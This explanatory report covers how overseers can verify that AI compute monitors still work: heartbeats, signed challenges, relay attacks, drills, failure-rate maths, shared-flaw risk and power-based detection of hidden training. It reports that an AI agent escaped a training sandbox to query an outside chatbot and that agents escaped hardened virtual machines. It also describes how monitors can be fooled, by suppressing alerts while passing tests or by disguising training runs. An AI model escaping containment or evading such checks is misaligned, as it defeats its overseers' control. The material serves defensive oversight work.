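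Supporters of flexHEGs have answers to some of Reber's concerns. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuits that destroy a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. They point out that a flexHEG used only for verification would not enforce anything. If it did enforce rules, several states would have to approve them, making it harder for one government to use the system for its own ends. They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing could be abused.

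These answers work best for flexHEGs that only verify. A guarantee processor that can stop a chip for breaking a rule or missing an update contains a kill switch, even if several governments have to agree before anyone can use it. An attacker who found a flaw in the processor might not need their approval. Reber's objection therefore applies to flexHEGs that also enforce rules, and supporters of that design have to argue that the danger from unregulated AI justifies the added risk.

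A chip without a dedicated kill switch still requires trust in its manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU already contains 10 to 40 small processors for managing the chip, some of which power a component with full access to the rest of the GPU. They think a manufacturer might be able to write firmware that makes an existing chip stop working unless it receives regular authorisation. Customers would have to install that firmware, but many would struggle to tell what a closed update did.

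China's regulator had a similar problem with the H20, because it could not confirm NVIDIA's denial by reading the chip's design. A foreign buyer could inspect an open guarantee processor but would still have to trust the manufacturer about the rest of the GPU.

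## How to verify that a monitor is alive

An overseer can use four tests to check whether an installed monitor still works months later, which inspecting its design does not show. Each test exercises more of the system than the one before. A heartbeat shows that something can send messages. A signed answer to a fresh random challenge shows that the holder of a particular key is responding now. A harmless test event that must produce an alert exercises detection and reporting, and a drill that really stops the workload also exercises the response.

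A heartbeat costs almost nothing and can run every minute. A drill interrupts useful work, so few companies will want one every day.

### Heartbeats

A missing heartbeat may mean that the monitor has failed, but networks also lose messages for harmless reasons. Suppose 10,000 monitors each send one message a minute and the network loses 1% of them at random. A receiver that raised an alarm for every missing message would produce about 144,000 false alarms a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would cut this to about 14 a day. Waiting for five would cut it to about one every two years, but the receiver would then take about five minutes to notice a real failure. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more common than this.

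A heartbeat that arrives on time proves only that something can send it. The sender might be a routine still running in a monitor that has otherwise crashed, like the timer routine in Toyota's engine computer. If the message is unsigned, another program on the network could send a copy. A compromised monitor can also send heartbeats, as infected iLO controllers reported updates that had never happened.

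Something also has to respond when the messages stop. An authenticated watchdog automatically stops the workload if a renewal is missing, but an ordinary heartbeat has no effect unless a person or program is checking for it.

### Signed answers and freshness

An overseer can rule out simple copying by asking the monitor to sign a nonce, the unpredictable number used in attestation. Only someone who holds the monitor's key can produce the signature.

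RFC 9334, the attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, describes three ways to establish freshness: nonces, timestamps, and epoch markers. The document is informational and does not set a binding internet standard.

With a nonce, the overseer needs only its own clock. If it sends the nonce at time *s* and receives a valid reply at time *r*, the signature is at most *r* − *s* old. But the overseer has to contact every monitor and remember which nonce it sent to each. Nonces are still the common choice, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for delivering a nonce to a device that is applying for a digital certificate.

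With timestamps, the monitor signs the current time along with its statement. This works even if the data centre allows only outgoing messages, because the overseer never has to send a challenge. But both sides need clocks that agree, and an intruder must not be able to change the monitor's clock. If the host could set that clock forward, the monitor might sign statements with future times, which would still look current after it had stopped working.

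An epoch marker is an unpredictable value that a server broadcasts to everyone at regular intervals. Each monitor includes the latest marker in what it signs, which proves that it signed after the marker came out. One broadcast can serve 10,000 monitors, so the overseer does not need to track a separate challenge for each. Markers show a statement's age less precisely than separate challenges do, because messages take time to arrive and a receiver may have to accept the previous marker as well as the current one. If the server sends a new marker every hour, a statement could be almost two hours old and still pass. An attacker who delayed the markers on their way to the receiver could get even older statements accepted.

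All three methods show only how recent the signature is. They do not show whether the monitor can still detect anything, because signing and detection are separate functions. They also depend on the signing key staying secret, which TEE.fail showed is not guaranteed.

### Answers from the wrong machine

A fresh and genuine signature can still come from a machine other than the one the overseer meant to test. Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet found this weakness in attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic.

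A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which two computers agree on secret keys. Some confidential computing products include attestation in the handshake, so a customer can check the code at the other end before sending private data. Sardar's team analysed these designs with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The team reported in a 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, that attestation within the handshake may not be enough to tie the evidence to the data that follows.

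In a relay attack, an impostor presents evidence from a genuine machine elsewhere. A nonce does not prevent this, because the genuine machine did sign the new number. The customer sees a valid, current statement about approved code but is connected to a computer that may be running something else.

The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, affected Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), it affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, and its severity score was 7.5 out of 10. The attack was harder to carry out because the attacker first had to extract a temporary connection key. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk, such as keeping the processor's firmware up to date, but no complete workaround.

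The team fixes this by making the signed statement depend on the connection. Both ends of a TLS connection can compute a value from their shared secret keys. If the monitor signs that value, its statement will not match a connection to any other machine. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) told the IETF's TLS group that evidence without this link remains open to relay attacks. He also argued that putting attestation in the handshake adds needless complexity, because a long-lived connection needs a later check anyway.

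The standards response took most of a year. Sardar's team first contacted a vendor in October 2025 and informed the IETF in January 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived the code of its own implementation five days after it was declared vulnerable on 17 July, according to the timeline in a later version of the team's IETF draft. The vulnerable standards proposal was withdrawn.

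In an August IETF draft, the team objects that a successor proposal still ties the attestation to the connection without a shared secret, so the handshake remains open to a relay attack. The successor adds a second attestation after the handshake, which may prevent the attack. In July, slides by Sardar (2026) listed five more vulnerabilities awaiting disclosure, three with a severity score of 9.1.

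Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the fault is in the link between the attestation and the connection, not in the hardware, so the finding does not mean confidential computing is broken. He recommends checking a machine before giving it the secrets it needs. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built this way, but his description of the fault matches the researchers'. The fault still matters to an overseer, because a company with one working monitor might be able to use it to answer checks meant for servers whose monitors were dead. Giving each monitor its own key, and recording at installation which server it belongs to, would make this harder.

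### Test events

A monitor may send a correct answer from the right machine and still be unable to recognise a problem. A test event, which is a harmless action that the monitor should report, can check for this. For DOCA Argus, the event could be running a program that does nothing and is not on the approved list. Antivirus software has long had a standard test of this kind, the EICAR file, a short, harmless file that products are designed to report as malware.

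The test has to begin where a real incident would. If staff feed an example directly into the software that judges events, they bypass the software that collects data from the host, which may be the part that has failed. The event also has to last long enough for the monitor to catch it, because Argus can miss a program that starts and ends between two scans. The test passes only if, within a set time, the alert reaches the person or system that is supposed to respond.

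OpenAI uses AI models to watch for misbehaviour by its other models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests of this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. Staff already know what the monitor should have flagged in a recorded incident, but the incident tests the live system only if it enters by the same route as real traffic. Audits can turn up behaviour that nobody thought to simulate.

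A successful test proves only that the monitor detects the event tested. An antivirus program could recognise the EICAR test file from its exact contents and miss every real virus. An overseer should therefore vary the tests and include at least one for each kind of event the monitor is supposed to report.

Testing a monitor on one workload also doesn't show whether other workloads are connected to it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that OpenAI's internal monitoring did not cover training runs that used reinforcement learning when METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, began reviewing it in July 2026. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. To find gaps like this, an overseer needs a list of running jobs from a source other than the monitor, such as the system that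 allocates chips.

### Drills that stop the workload

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 showed why a working alarm is not enough to stop a training run. An AI agent in a training sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

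A test event would not have revealed the fault, because detection and reporting both worked. Only a drill that tried to stop a real run could have exposed it in advance.

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

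1. A monitoring model reviews the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
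4. If the job has lost permission, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce it. Control Room is also fail-closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This covers all of OpenAI's research on its most capable models, and the company is extending it to other research. A Control Room failure would therefore be hard to miss, because much work would stop.

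The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. In the September incident, 15 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert, so a faster stop would have removed most of the delay but not those 15 minutes. An overseer should time the whole sequence, from the first forbidden action to the last output. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI has also shortened the sequence by removing a human step, so jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

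A program that an agent launched could keep running after the model's output has been stopped, so a drill should also check for leftover programs and open connections. Copies of the model may also keep running elsewhere. Stan cites experts who point out that large models run in many data centres designed to survive the loss of any one part, and that the developer may not control all of them.

A single successful drill is weak evidence. If *n* randomly timed drills all succeed, an overseer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 30 successes, the failure rate could still be almost 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300. Governments have begun to ask for repeated checks. Two days before the OpenAI incident, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models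 and to check regularly that it works.

OpenAI also tests the barriers around its models by having its strongest models continually try to get past them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. In an earlier round, described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, AI agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly separate tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training. These tests are worth repeating because any change to the software can open a new gap. But they test containment, and a sandbox can hold even when the monitor watching it has stopped working.

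### How often to test

Safety engineers have a simple formula for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a fire alarm. Suppose a monitor suffers undetected failures at an average rate of *L* a year, and staff test it every *T* years and repair any fault at once. The chance that it fails between two tests is about *L* × *T*. A failure is equally likely to come early or late in that period, so on average the monitor stays dead for half of it. The average chance that the monitor is dead when needed is therefore about

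*L* × *T* / 2.

This approximation works when *L* × *T* is small. The exact formula is

1 − (1 − e^(−*LT*)) / (*LT*).

Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, each with one monitor, and *L* is 0.1, or one undetected failure per monitor every ten years. With yearly tests, the exact formula gives about 480 dead monitors at any time. Tests every 30 days reduce the number to 41, and daily tests to 1.4.

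The assumed rate may be wrong, but the company can soon correct it from the test results. At a rate of 0.1, each monthly round should find about 82 newly dead monitors. If it finds 160, the true rate is about twice as high. Repair time also adds to the number of unmonitored servers. If staff take three days to replace a dead monitor, about eight more servers will be without a working one at any time, but the company knows which servers those are and can stop their workloads.

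A company can also use the formula to estimate how many dead monitors it would miss by relying on heartbeats alone. Suppose a daily heartbeat check reveals 60% of failures, and the other 40% stop detection but leave the heartbeat running. If staff add a monthly test event that catches the rest, about 17 monitors will be dead at any time. Without that test, the hidden failures accumulate, and over a five-year service life an average of about 940 monitors would be dead while still sending heartbeats.

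### Adding a second monitor

Common-cause failures limit how much a second monitor on each server can help. Engineers describe them with a share *B*, the fraction of failures that disable both monitors together, such as a faulty update sent to both. If staff test both at the same time, the average chance that both are dead is about

*B* × *L* × *T* / 2 + ((1 − *B*) × *L* × *T*)² / 3.

The part before the plus sign covers shared faults, and the rest covers the chance that each monitor fails separately before the next test. The table applies the formula to the same 10,000 servers, using exact values for the yearly tests, where the approximation is less accurate.

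| Time between tests | Servers with no working monitor: one monitor each | Two monitors, 10% common-cause share | Two fully independent monitors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One year | 484 | 75 | 31 |
| 30 days | 41 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| One day | 1.4 | 0.14 | Less than 0.001 |

With monthly tests, the second monitor reduces the number of unprotected servers about tenfold. If the two monitors were fully independent, the reduction would be about 180-fold. Shared faults account for nearly all of the difference, so a third monitor vulnerable to the same faults would add very little. A company would gain more by using different hardware and software for the second monitor and by updating the two on different days.

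One monitor tested daily also leaves fewer servers unprotected than two tested monthly (1.4 instead of 4.3), so a company should probably improve its testing before it buys more hardware. If it already has two monitors, it can test them alternately, one every 15 days, and check both whenever either fails. That would roughly halve the 4.3 unprotected servers, because a shared fault would be found sooner.

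### An adversary who passes the tests

These calculations cover random faults, such as a worn-out part or a crashed program. They assume that a failure is unrelated to the timing of the tests and that the next test will reveal it. Neither assumption holds for an intruder who controls the monitor. The intruder could leave the heartbeat, the signing key and the test alarms working and suppress only the alerts about their own activity. Testing daily instead of yearly would not reveal this.

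An intruder who knew the test schedule could also switch the monitor off between tests. Random timing makes this harder. If an average of *r* tests a day come at random times, and an intruder needs the monitor off for *d* days, the chance of avoiding every test is e^(−*rd*). For an intruder who needs six hours, that chance is 78% with an average of one test a day and about 0.25% with an average of one an hour.

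Tests should also be hard to distinguish from real incidents. Suppose half of the dangerous-looking events on a server are tests, and an intruder has made the monitor suppress events of that type without being able to tell which are real. After five suppressed events, there is about a 97% chance that at least one was a test. This protection disappears if the intruder's own actions carry a marker that the altered monitor can detect, because it can then suppress only those events.

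AI agents do not yet seem good at this kind of concealment. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR researcher Rein (2026) notes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and records of their reasoning. But he warns that such records help against a hostile agent only if the agent cannot interfere with them. He recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display it as critical security infrastructure.

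An overseer who suspects deliberate tampering needs evidence that does not pass through the monitor. Network equipment elsewhere in the data centre might show traffic that the monitor never reported, and power meters might show that a supposedly idle server is drawing a lot of power. The overseer can also hire a red team to try to defeat the monitor as an intruder would. This can find weaknesses that routine tests miss, but it does not give a value for *L*. An intruder who finds a reliable way to disable one monitor may be able to disable every monitor of that type on the same day.

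## When a privileged monitor becomes a single point of compromise

Frequent testing finds broken monitors, but it does little about a flaw that lets an intruder take over every monitor of one type at once. Whether an operator should accept that risk depends partly on the effectiveness of the usual alternative, security software running on the host.

### How often intruders disable host security software

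Ransomware attackers who try to remove a victim's security software nearly always succeed. Cisco Talos' *2024 Year in Review* (2025) reports that attackers removed it in 48% of the cases its incident responders handled, and tried but failed in 4%. They made no attempt in 31% of cases, and the outcome of the remaining 17% is unknown. These figures probably make host security software look worse than it is, because a company that stops an attack early has less reason to call in incident responders.

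Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, with attackers disabling or modifying security tools in 10.2% of cases. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, also counts espionage and data theft, where an intruder may leave the software running to avoid attention. Attackers removed traces of their activity more often, in 24.8% of cases.

Some gaps exist before the intruder arrives. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) found unprotected computers in 29% of 661 cases. Missing logs were even more common, partly because some firewalls keep records for only seven days, or even 24 hours.

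An isolated monitor makes it harder for an intruder to hide, because administrator rights on the server may not be enough to stop it from reporting. The intruder also has to break into the monitor's separate device or falsify the data it reads. Either step takes time and may leave evidence. The monitor can also store its records where the intruder cannot delete them. The operator still has to install it on every server and read its reports.

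### Why attackers target systems that control many servers

Attackers already look for systems that give them control of many machines. In *Ransomware Under Pressure*, Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) report that about 43% of the ransomware intrusions Mandiant handled in 2025 targeted virtualisation infrastructure, up from 29% in 2024. This infrastructure includes hypervisors and the central servers that manage them.

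Many hypervisors cannot run ordinary security software. Mandiant describes intruders who used a hypervisor to copy or encrypt the disks of virtual machines while the security software inside those machines detected nothing. These attacks are a reason to put a monitor below the operating system, but they also show how much an attacker gains by taking over that layer.

A safeguard's privileges can also help an attacker. In two cases, intruders took over the accounts that linked a company's backup system to its virtualisation platform. The company needed those accounts to restore its machines, but the intruders used them to destroy the backups.

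An intruder who captured the monitor could use it to hide their activity. If the monitor could also restart servers or replace their firmware, the intruder could do so too. Every server in a data centre may run the same supplier's firmware, as can happen with AMI's MegaRAC, so a single flaw could expose them all.

### A worked example with 10,000 servers

Suppose a company has *N* servers, each with one monitor. In a given year, each monitor has a chance *p* of failing to an attacker on its own, and there is a chance *s* that a shared flaw blinds them all. The average number of servers that lose their monitor during the year is

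*N* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*).

The table compares two fleets of 10,000 servers. The percentages in its first two rows are assumptions.

| | Security software on the host | Isolated monitors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yearly chance that an attacker disables a given monitor | 2% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance that a shared flaw blinds every server | 0% | 1% |
| Average number of servers blinded in a year | 200 | 110 |
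| Number in a typical year | About 200 | About 10 |
| Chance of losing every monitor at least once in ten years | Practically zero | 9.6% |

Isolated monitors do better on average and much better in a typical year, but they add the possibility of total loss. If the yearly chance of a shared flaw is above about 1.9%, they do worse even on average.

A company could not learn from its own experience which side of that line it was on. If the chance of a total loss were 1% a year, the company would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it were 2% a year, the company would still have an 82% chance. Ten years without a total loss would therefore be weak evidence about which kind of monitor was safer.

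The assumed 2% for host software has no direct support in the incident data either. Cisco Talos counted attacks, not servers. To turn its 48% into a yearly rate per server, a company would also need to know how often attackers get in and how many servers they reach. For example, an attack once every ten years that reached 42% of the servers would give

0.10 × 0.48 × 0.42 ≈ 2%.

An average of about 200 servers a year would still lose their protection, but in about 95% of years none would, and in the remaining years 4,200 would lose it together. The Warlock ransomware attack of July 2026 caused this kind of clustered loss.

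The table also assumes that host software has no shared flaws, which favours host software. If host software also had a 1% yearly chance of total loss from a shared flaw, its average would rise to 298 blinded servers. Isolated monitors would then have fewer blinded servers on average as long as their own yearly chance of such a loss stayed below about 2.9%.

### What the averages leave out

The most important omission is whether the monitors can control their hosts. An intruder who disables a server's security software usually has administrator rights there already, so the intruder had already taken over most of the 200 blinded servers. If a shared flaw blinds 10,000 read-only monitors, the intruder still has to break into each server. But if the monitors can control their hosts, the same flaw could give the intruder all 10,000 servers, including those with no other weakness.

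The calculation also ignores how long each server goes unmonitored. Sophos reports a median of three days between the start of an attack and its detection, while Mandiant reports 14. If host software stayed off for 14 days each time an attacker disabled it, the 200 losses would add up to 2,800 server-days without monitoring a year. A shared flaw in the isolated monitors that had only a 1% chance of occurring but took 90 days to fix would cause an average of 9,000. The isolated monitors would then do worse, unless the company discovered the flaw sooner and stopped the affected workloads.

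The overseer's goal also matters. A thief might need only one unwatched server to steal a model's weights, and both fleets would almost certainly have at least one during the year. A company hiding a large training run would need thousands of unwatched servers at once, so a regulator looking for secret training runs should worry more about total loss than about the average.

### The CrowdStrike outage

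In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, a widely used security monitor, crashed millions of computers. Falcon puts a sensor on each customer's machine, with a component in the operating system's kernel. From there it can detect and block malware that starts before ordinary programs.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at more than 8.5 million. The outage hit governments, critical infrastructure and large companies, and the journalist Eric Geller reports that it caused billions of dollars in damage.

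CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of detection rule introduced that February. The definition of this rule type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Early rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list. Because the sensor was running in the kernel, this error crashed the whole computer.

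Several checks had missed the mistake. The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the last input. The program that approved new rules was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had sent several earlier rules of this type without trouble, which seemed to confirm that the design worked.

By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again. Part of the sensor loads early in startup, so a fault there can stop a computer before it downloads a correction. A BMC can help repair a computer in this state.

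CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check to stop the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every new rule, releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

Microsoft responded with a programme to make Windows more resilient, partly by moving security products out of the kernel. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for July 2025 that would let security companies build products that run like ordinary applications, so a fault in one should do less damage. But CrowdStrike said in 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could manage without a kernel component.

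The comparison with Falcon is limited because Falcon was not hardware-isolated. A crash in DOCA Argus would leave the host running. But one bad update to fail-closed monitors could still halt a whole data centre, even if each monitor ran on its own hardware.

The outage also shows a limit of attestation. The faulty update changed the sensor's detection rules, which CrowdStrike classes as configuration data, but not its code. An attestation that covered only the code would still have matched the approved version. An overseer should therefore ask for evidence of which rules a monitor is using, as well as which program it is running.

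CrowdStrike's customers knew that something was wrong because their machines crashed. An update that crashed nothing but stopped a monitor from recognising certain events could go unnoticed for much longer. An attacker who took over a supplier's update system might choose that kind of change.

### Read-only monitors

An intruder gains less by compromising a read-only monitor, because the monitor cannot change the server it watches. It can still be a valuable target if it reads the server's main memory, since the intruder may obtain passwords, customer data or parts of an AI model.

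The restriction also has to apply to the hardware. Argus only reads the host's memory, but the BlueField card it runs on can also write to that memory. Someone who took over the card might not be bound by Argus's restrictions. A sensor clamped around a power cable offers a stronger guarantee because it cannot send instructions to the server.

The drawback of a read-only monitor is that someone must act on its alerts. Cisco Talos saw many ransomware attacks succeed where companies had set their security software to "audit-only" mode, which alerted an administrator but did not block the attack.

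A designer could divide the work between two devices. One would read and report, and the other could stop the workload but could not read memory, change startup settings or install firmware. An intruder who took control of the stopping device could cause an outage but could not use the device to take over the server. An outage on every server at once would still be serious, so the stopping devices would also need protection against shared faults.

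A BMC is a poor candidate for a read-only monitor because administrators rely on it to control the server. To make it read-only, its operator would have to disable many of the functions that make it useful for repairs.

### Staged updates and shared approval

CrowdStrike's staged releases send an update to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups if no problems appear. With 10,000 servers and a first group of 100, an update that crashed machines immediately would stop 100 servers instead of all of them. If half of the 1% yearly chance of total loss in the worked example came from bad updates, and staging always caught them in the first group, the average number of blinded servers would fall from 110 to about 60.

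Staging an update works only if someone checks for the right kind of failure. A crash is obvious, but a monitor that can no longer detect one kind of event may look healthy. Staff would therefore need to run test events in each group before releasing the update to the next.

Updating monitors in stages also delays urgent repairs. With five groups and a two-day wait between them, the last group would get a security fix eight days after the first. Staging also doesn't protect against a flaw already in every monitor, such as the MegaRAC login bypass, so each monitor stays exposed until it gets the fix.

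Requiring several parties to approve each update addresses a different danger, which is that an attacker or corrupt insider might use a supplier's signing key. Suppose an update needs signatures from three of five organisations, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing its key to an attacker in a given year. The chance that at least three lose their keys in the same year is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key holder. The benefit would be much smaller if all five kept their keys in the same vulnerable product.

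Extra signatures alone would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because the faulty rules had already passed the company's own checks. The approvers would have had to run different tests to catch the fault. Approval also does not help if an attacker can take over a monitor without installing an update, as with the MegaRAC bypass.

The control CrowdStrike now gives its customers over updates is a limited form of shared approval. It makes sense when the customer wants the monitor to work. But a company under investigation could use the same control to delay an update that would expose it. A regulator could allow a few days for testing and then treat any server without the update as unmonitored.

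### Identifying AI workloads from power use

A second monitor of a different kind is less likely to share the first one's faults. If two types of monitor each had an independent 1% chance of failing completely in a given year, both would fail in the same year about once every 10,000 years.

Power use is a promising basis for a second monitor because a GPU cannot compute without drawing current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. They then tested whether a classifier could tell if the GPU was training a model, using a finished model to produce answers, or doing something unrelated to AI.

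The classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false identifications, averaged 0.955 out of 1 across the three categories. Training was especially easy to recognise because each round ends with a weight update, which has a distinctive power pattern. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and the classifier worked nearly as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second, so an inspector might be able to use cheaper recording equipment.

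Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they tried to disguise training as ordinary use of a model. The table shows how often the classifier still recognised training. No version of the classifier had learned from the disguise it was tested on, but the version in the last column had learned from the other three.

| Workload | Classifier trained on ordinary workloads | Classifier also trained on other disguises |
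|---|---:|---:|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% |
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Hardest disguise, with an extra detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The extra rule made a large difference, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it to catch that disguise, so its success is weaker evidence that it would catch disguises nobody has tried yet. The four disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. A company using them would need more chips or more time, and either would give an overseer more chances to notice.

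If the 97% accuracy held across a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, one round of recordings would still give about 300 wrong answers. Repeating the test would help only if the mistakes were not the same each time. The results come from a single GPU and from models with at most 21 billion parameters, so the method still needs testing on other hardware and on larger models spread across many chips.

The probe cannot show what a model is learning or whether its answers are dangerous. It also needs physical access, protection against tampering and probably continuous monitoring on site. A company that would not let a regulator's device read its servers' memory might still accept a probe that exposes much less. Power readings still carry some risk, because researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover details of the models running on them.

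### Telemetry and timing tests

A cheaper approach uses measurements that the GPU already reports, such as power use and temperature. Gargiulo and Kulp describe a 2026 study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that used these readings to detect hidden training. The method averaged 98.2% accuracy across 20 kinds of disguise, but only 42.6% on the hardest one. It needed recordings of 15 to 60 seconds, compared with five seconds for the power probe.

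Like the unsigned readings in Fleet Intelligence, these readings depend on an honest host, and a better classifier would not fix that. Telemetry may be good enough for a company checking its own servers, but it would have the same weakness as any other monitor that relies on the host's reports.

Monfared and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a GPU can do extra work, without trusting the host or the GPU's firmware. The overseer sends the GPU a fresh problem that takes a known amount of computation to solve, then checks the answer and how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should take longer. To meet a required rate of *R* problems a second, the GPU must average no more than 1/*R* seconds per problem.

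Different problems test different parts of the chip. Some need many calculations at once, while others must run one step after another. Large matrix multiplications test the circuits that do most of the computation in AI models, and a memory test checks whether data is on the GPU or in slower storage elsewhere.

These tests measure how busy a GPU is but do not identify the program using it. They also take up computing time and power the company could use for its own work. Monfared and colleagues present them as rough indicators of use, not as proof. An operator could presumably use an idle GPU nearby to answer for a busy one, so the overseer would need to test all the GPUs in a group at once.

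A power probe and a memory monitor have little hardware or software in common, so one flaw is unlikely to disable both. But if both send their results to the same server, an intruder who takes over that server can suppress the alarms from both.
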